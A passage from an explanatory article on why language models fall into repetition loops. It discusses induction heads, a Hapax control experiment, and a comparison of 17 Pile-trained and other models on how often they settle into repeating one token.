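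A direct test would be to run both models on the same ordinary prompts under greedy decoding and count the loops in their output. The model that ignored random tokens would be a useful control, though its training stopped at 5,000 steps. If the stricter Hapax model looped as often as the ordinary one, the result would be strong evidence that natural loops don't need induction heads. This result would also fit Mahaut and Franzon's report that such loops appear early in Pythia's training, while the heads for prompted repetition specialise gradually.

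Fewer loops in Hapax would be harder to interpret, because the model has weaker induction heads and has also learned to avoid repeated pairs, and either could stop a loop. Removing the copy-suppressing heads from the trained model would help separate the two explanations. If the model then began to loop, the learned avoidance had been preventing loops; if it still didn't, the weaker induction heads would be the more likely reason.

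### Seventeen models, two tokens at a time

If training text alone determined how much a model repeats, models trained on the same text should repeat to a similar degree. In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga tested 17 existing models from 96 starts each, with only the last two tokens as context. Eight of them often settled on one token and repeated it forever.

Four models of similar size, all trained on the Pile, differed widely in how often they ended on a self-repeating token. Pythia-160M did so from 43% of its starting points and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, while the comparable RWKV and Mamba models never did. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, so the type of model doesn't explain the difference between them. Something other than the corpus and the number of parameters must matter, such as the tokenizer, the order of the data or the training settings.

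Removing near-duplicate documents made little difference. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model settled on one token from 46% of its starts, compared with 43% for the version trained on the deduplicated Pile. But the deduplicated Pile is smaller, and that version went through it about one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition that deduplication had removed.

Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that these results can't overturn the experiments by Li and colleagues, because they come from comparing finished models without changing how any were trained. The tests also used contexts of only two tokens, and the models generated no ordinary text. With a 16-token window, the effect disappeared in four of six models, and a nine-token prefix could also change the outcome. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate output in 1.9% of texts generated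 by DeepSeek models and 10.3% of those generated by Qwen models. But the two families had different training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the model.
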